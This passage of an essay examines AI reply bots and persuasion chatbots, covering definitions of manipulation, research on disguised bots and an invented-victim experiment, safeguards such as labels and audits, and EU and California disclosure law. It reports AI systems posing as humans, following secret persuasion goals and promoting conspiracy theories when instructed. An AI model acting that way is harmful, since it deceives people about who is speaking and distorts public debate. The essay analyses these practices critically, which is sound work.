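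According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a chatbot manipulates people when it pursues an undisclosed goal that they have not agreed to and have no reason to suspect. The chatbot with secret instructions to argue about basic income would meet this definition even if all its arguments were sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. But the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be covert. In everyday life, for instance, someone who says "if you loved me, you would sign" manipulates the listener while hiding very little.

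Whether the stock warnings in Bär and colleagues' experiment, the only replies that reduced hateful posts, were manipulative depends on which of these accounts is applied. It is probably true that an employer may see Martin's comment, and the purpose of telling him so is obvious. But the warning gives him a reason to stop posting without giving him a reason to think better of refugees. El-Sayed and colleagues count threats and deliberately stirring up fear as manipulative strategies. The warning is closer to advice if the sender is only pointing out an existing risk, but it would be a threat if the sender were prepared to contact Martin's employer.

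Presenting large numbers of facts raises a similar problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) states that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 contests with human persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anyone could check while talking. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that giving reasons in technical language the listener cannot follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The same could be true of giving more evidence than the listener has time to examine.

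El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm caused by the process of influence from harm caused by its outcome. Honest persuasion can end badly, for example when someone gives a child a recommended healthy meal without knowing about an allergy, and manipulation can wrong a person even if the outcome is good. This distinction helps with counter-speech because people who disagree about the hostel can still agree that nobody should lie to Martin about it.

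### Six questions and four cases

These accounts suggest questions to ask about any exchange. The table applies them to a conversation with DebunkBot, a correction from a bot whose label names its operator, a reply from a disguised account like those Bär and colleagues used, and a reply from an invented victim like those in the Zurich experiment.

| Question | Invited debunking | Labelled correction | Apparently ordinary user | Invented victim |
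|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the statements true, and is the overall impression accurate? | Mostly | Yes, if the operator checks them | The argument may be true, but the sender's identity is false | No |
| Do people know they are dealing with an AI? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Do they know who runs it and why? | Not always the purpose | Yes | No | No |
| Did they choose the exchange? | Yes | No | No | They may have invited replies, but from people |
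| Does the operator use personal information? | Only what they volunteer | No | Usually only the post | Sometimes, inferred from old posts |
| Can they leave or answer back? | Yes | Yes, in public | Yes, but without knowing whom they are answering | Yes, but doubting a victim feels cruel |

The invited conversation does best. A fact-check of a sample of the AI's arguments found 99% of them true, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. But although participants in the standard procedure knew they were talking to an AI, nobody warned them that it would try to change their minds. An operator could easily add that warning.

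Martin did not ask for the labelled correction, but he made his claim in public, where anyone may answer it. Consent matters less for one public reply than for a long private conversation. It would matter more if the bot followed him from one discussion to the next.

The disguised account deceives readers even if everything in its reply is true, because the sender's identity is part of the message, as Munger's experiment showed. When Jonas answers Martin, Leyla learns that at least one neighbour disagrees with the attack. If Jonas were software, she would form a false belief about the town, even if his police figures were accurate.

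The invented victim's false identity also serves as evidence. Readers cannot check the story, and decent people hesitate to question someone who describes an assault. Readers who later discover the lie may become less willing to believe actual survivors.

An operator can't make up for a serious failure on one question by doing well on the others. For example, letting people answer back makes little difference if the bot invents a victim.

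### Does a good aim excuse concealment?

The Zurich researchers argued that their subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, holds that manipulation always counts against an action but that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh it. His view allows such a defence.

Concealment could be justified only if it achieved something that an open approach could not. The experiments give little sign that it does, and posing as a human did not make Chen and colleagues' chatbot more effective. If concealment did help, that would suggest people give the message less weight when they know who sent it, so hiding the sender would deprive them of a fact they consider relevant.

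Disguised bots also harm other people, because each one makes it easier for Martin to dismiss Jonas as software. The hostel's opponents believe in their cause too, so a rule that allowed concealment for good causes would, in practice, allow it for anyone sincere.

Secrecy is easier to justify in research on deception or in undercover police work, where an ethics committee or a court can decide whether it is necessary. The operator of a reply bot usually has no such supervisor. An ethics committee did advise on the Zurich experiment, but its advice was not binding.

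### Honest persuasion on a large scale

An organisation could be honest in each of a million conversations and still have a troubling amount of influence. It would choose which opinions to challenge, at a cost per conversation that volunteers could not match. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people can't review that many conversations, and that persuasion can happen gradually over a long period.

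Newspapers, churches and political parties have always had unequal reach, and free societies accept this. AI conversations may also have only modest effects, since most of the shift in the 2026 contests had faded months later.

But anyone can read a newspaper's editorial and publish an answer. Opponents of the hostel cannot answer arguments that a chatbot makes to their neighbours in private, because they don't know what it said. The objection is therefore stronger against private conversations than against public replies. Making each conversation more honest would not solve this problem. Having several independent operators, and letting outsiders see what each one argues, would help more.

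### What disclosure costs the persuader

Disclosure can tell people that they are dealing with an AI, who runs it, and what it is for. These facts affect persuasion differently.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to make it less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to debunking. Dolan (2025) concludes in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the arguments persuade people, not the messenger's identity. In the experiments Tomaino described, people who believed they were talking to an AI were even easier to persuade.

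Labelling a message as AI-written may weaken it more when it offers sympathy instead of facts, because people tend to find a message less empathic once they believe an AI wrote it. Bär and colleagues did not compare disguised bots with labelled ones, so their experiment cannot show how Martin would react to a label.

Revealing who is behind the AI can reduce its persuasive effect much more, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned participants about ChatGPT's political ties. This doesn't justify hiding the operator, but partial disclosure can mislead people. Participants read only about Sam Altman's donation to the other side. A fair notice would have mentioned his donations to both sides.

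Telling people the AI's purpose seems to make little difference. Costello and colleagues found that warning people about its aim did not clearly weaken its debunking.

### What each safeguard stops and misses

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Bots that pose as people | False or slanted content, and operators who ignore the rule |
| Accuracy rules | Invented facts | True statements that mislead |
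| Model refusals | Deception with well-guarded models | Open models and models with weaker safeguards |
| Opt-in | Unwanted private persuasion | Hidden aims in a conversation that someone chose |
| Limits on personal targeting | Use of fears or traits inferred from old posts | Misleading messages that need no personal data |
| Audits by opposed groups | One-sided selection of posts and errors that one side overlooks | Later changes to the system, and groups without an auditor |
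| Public prompts and logs | Secret instructions | Slant that the model learned in training |
| Platform bot rules | Automated accounts that the platform can detect | Convincing fake people |

Labels are the easiest safeguard to require, but they are probably also the easiest to overrate. In its *Position Statement*, the European think tank interface calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient, because users can't tell from a label whether the content is accurate. For example, a labelled bot could still falsely tell a whole town that burglaries had doubled.

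An instruction to be accurate covers some of what labels miss, and it weakened GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories far more than its debunking of them. However, the operator can delete the instruction. A refusal trained into the model is harder to remove, but most of the newer models that researchers tested promoted such theories when told to.

An operator with good intentions would lose little by limiting personal targeting, such as searching Martin's old posts for his politics or worries. In the largest study, personal information added very little to persuasion. The bot would still need to read the discussion around his comment to understand what he meant. An opt-in requirement would limit the operator much more, because Martin would probably never start the conversation.

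In an audit, the hostel's supporters and opponents could check the same random sample of posts, including those the bot had not answered, to examine both how the operator selects posts and what the bot writes. Community Notes raters, by contrast, decide whether a particular note appears. The auditors would need to repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions changed. They would also need to include refugees, because neither side might share their experience.

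Published instructions would have exposed the secret arguments about basic income. Conversation logs would show what a bot does with its instructions, but they can reveal private beliefs, and many people who used debunkbot.com did not want to share theirs. An operator could publish a sample with identifying details removed and let people opt out.

Researchers are also working on tools for people at risk of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that shows users a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Such a tool could help even if the chatbot's operator refused to cooperate. But it would need outside information to detect paltering, because the conversation alone does not show which facts the chatbot left out.

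Most of the safeguards in the table only restrain operators who accept them. A propagandist can choose an open model, remove the label and refuse an audit. The main defences against such an operator are detection by platforms and enforcement of the law. A platform rule that allows labelled bots but limits how often they reply would leave room for open counter-speech, which a ban on all bots would not.

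### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
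- These techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, and even if the harm falls on a third person. The Commission says the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. It also points to consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a decision. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

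A bot that posed as a person while giving Martin correct police figures would arguably use a deceptive technique. But if the worst result was that he deleted his comment, the harm would hardly be significant, so Article 5 would probably not prohibit the bot. A bot that spread false crime stories to turn the town against refugees could fall under the ban if violence was reasonably likely to follow.

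The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 5 of the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The new bans do not concern persuasion. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, matters more for a well-meant reply bot. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems covered. A single exchange can count as interaction. The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf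 they act. A notice hidden in the terms of use or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough.

The disclosure rule does not apply if people properly review AI-written messages and send them as the main participants in the conversation. Jonas could therefore use a drafting aid without a label. A bot is not exempt merely because a person could review its messages. It is less clear whether the rule applies when one employee approves hundreds of AI replies a day, so an operator might try to avoid disclosure through token review.

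Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, meaning organisations or professionals that use an AI system. They must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, including public security and politics. They can omit the label if a human has reviewed the substance, including the facts and not just the tone, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The duty does not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

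Article 50(2) also requires AI providers to add marks that software can read. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

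Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate and elections. These platforms must consider how fake or automated use of their service contributes to those risks. Article 35(1)(k) mentions prominent markings for deceptive images, audio and video, but not for text. The Act does not ban a well-meant reply bot or require its operator to register, so whether the bot can post depends largely on the platform's own rules.

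### Bot disclosure in California

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower than Article 50. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The purpose must also be to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes liability.

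A disguised bot that corrected Martin's burglary figures would break neither part of this law. Even if the hostel were the subject of a local vote, the bot would break the law only if its operator intended to deceive people about the content, not just about who wrote it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have changed the law, stalled in committee in August 2025, and the legislative session has since ended.

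Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several other AI laws in 2026. One requires large businesses to disclose customer-service chatbots, and another bars companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human. Neither covers an uninvited reply from a civil-society group's bot.

| Rule | Labelled bot that names its operator | The same bot posing as a local resident |
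|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed if its methods are honest | Probably allowed, unless significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Complies if people see the label in time | Breach by the provider, unless an exemption applies |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Complies | Breach by a professional deployer if the text informs the public and lacks proper human review |
| Digital Services Act | The platform decides whether to allow it | The platform may have to act if such accounts create a systemic risk |
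| California's bot law | Allowed | Allowed, unless it knowingly deceives people about content to make a sale or influence a vote |

### Exemptions for researchers and governments

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used only for scientific research. According to the European Commission, researchers testing whether people can recognise an AI in conversation do not have to disclose the AI. A study like the Zurich experiment might therefore be exempt from the labelling rules, although data protection law and research ethics would still apply. This leaves much of the decision about disguised bots in research to ethics committees.

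Article 50(1) also exempts AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The Commission's example is an AI undercover agent, and the exemption can cover public authorities other than the police. The authorising law must specify the purpose and protect other people's rights. In a country where insulting a minister is a crime, a similar exemption with weaker protections would let the state use AI systems posing as citizens to argue with its critics.

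A government wouldn't need new technology to turn a detector of attacks on refugees into a detector of insults to officials. Someone would only have to change the labels in its training data. The United Nations' working definition of hate speech excludes remarks about states, but it would not bind the government. The system would also produce a list of people whose posts it flagged, which the police could use.

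A label might make matters worse. If a reply were marked as coming from the interior ministry, Martin would realize that the ministry had noticed him, and he might delete a lawful complaint about the hostel out of fear. This could happen even if every fact in the reply were true.

A public body that wanted to counter hate speech could fund an independent organisation to run the bot rather than run it itself. The contract could bar the organisation from using the bot to answer criticism of officials and from giving the government the names of people the bot replied to. These terms would protect people only if courts, journalists and other outsiders could check that both sides kept to them.
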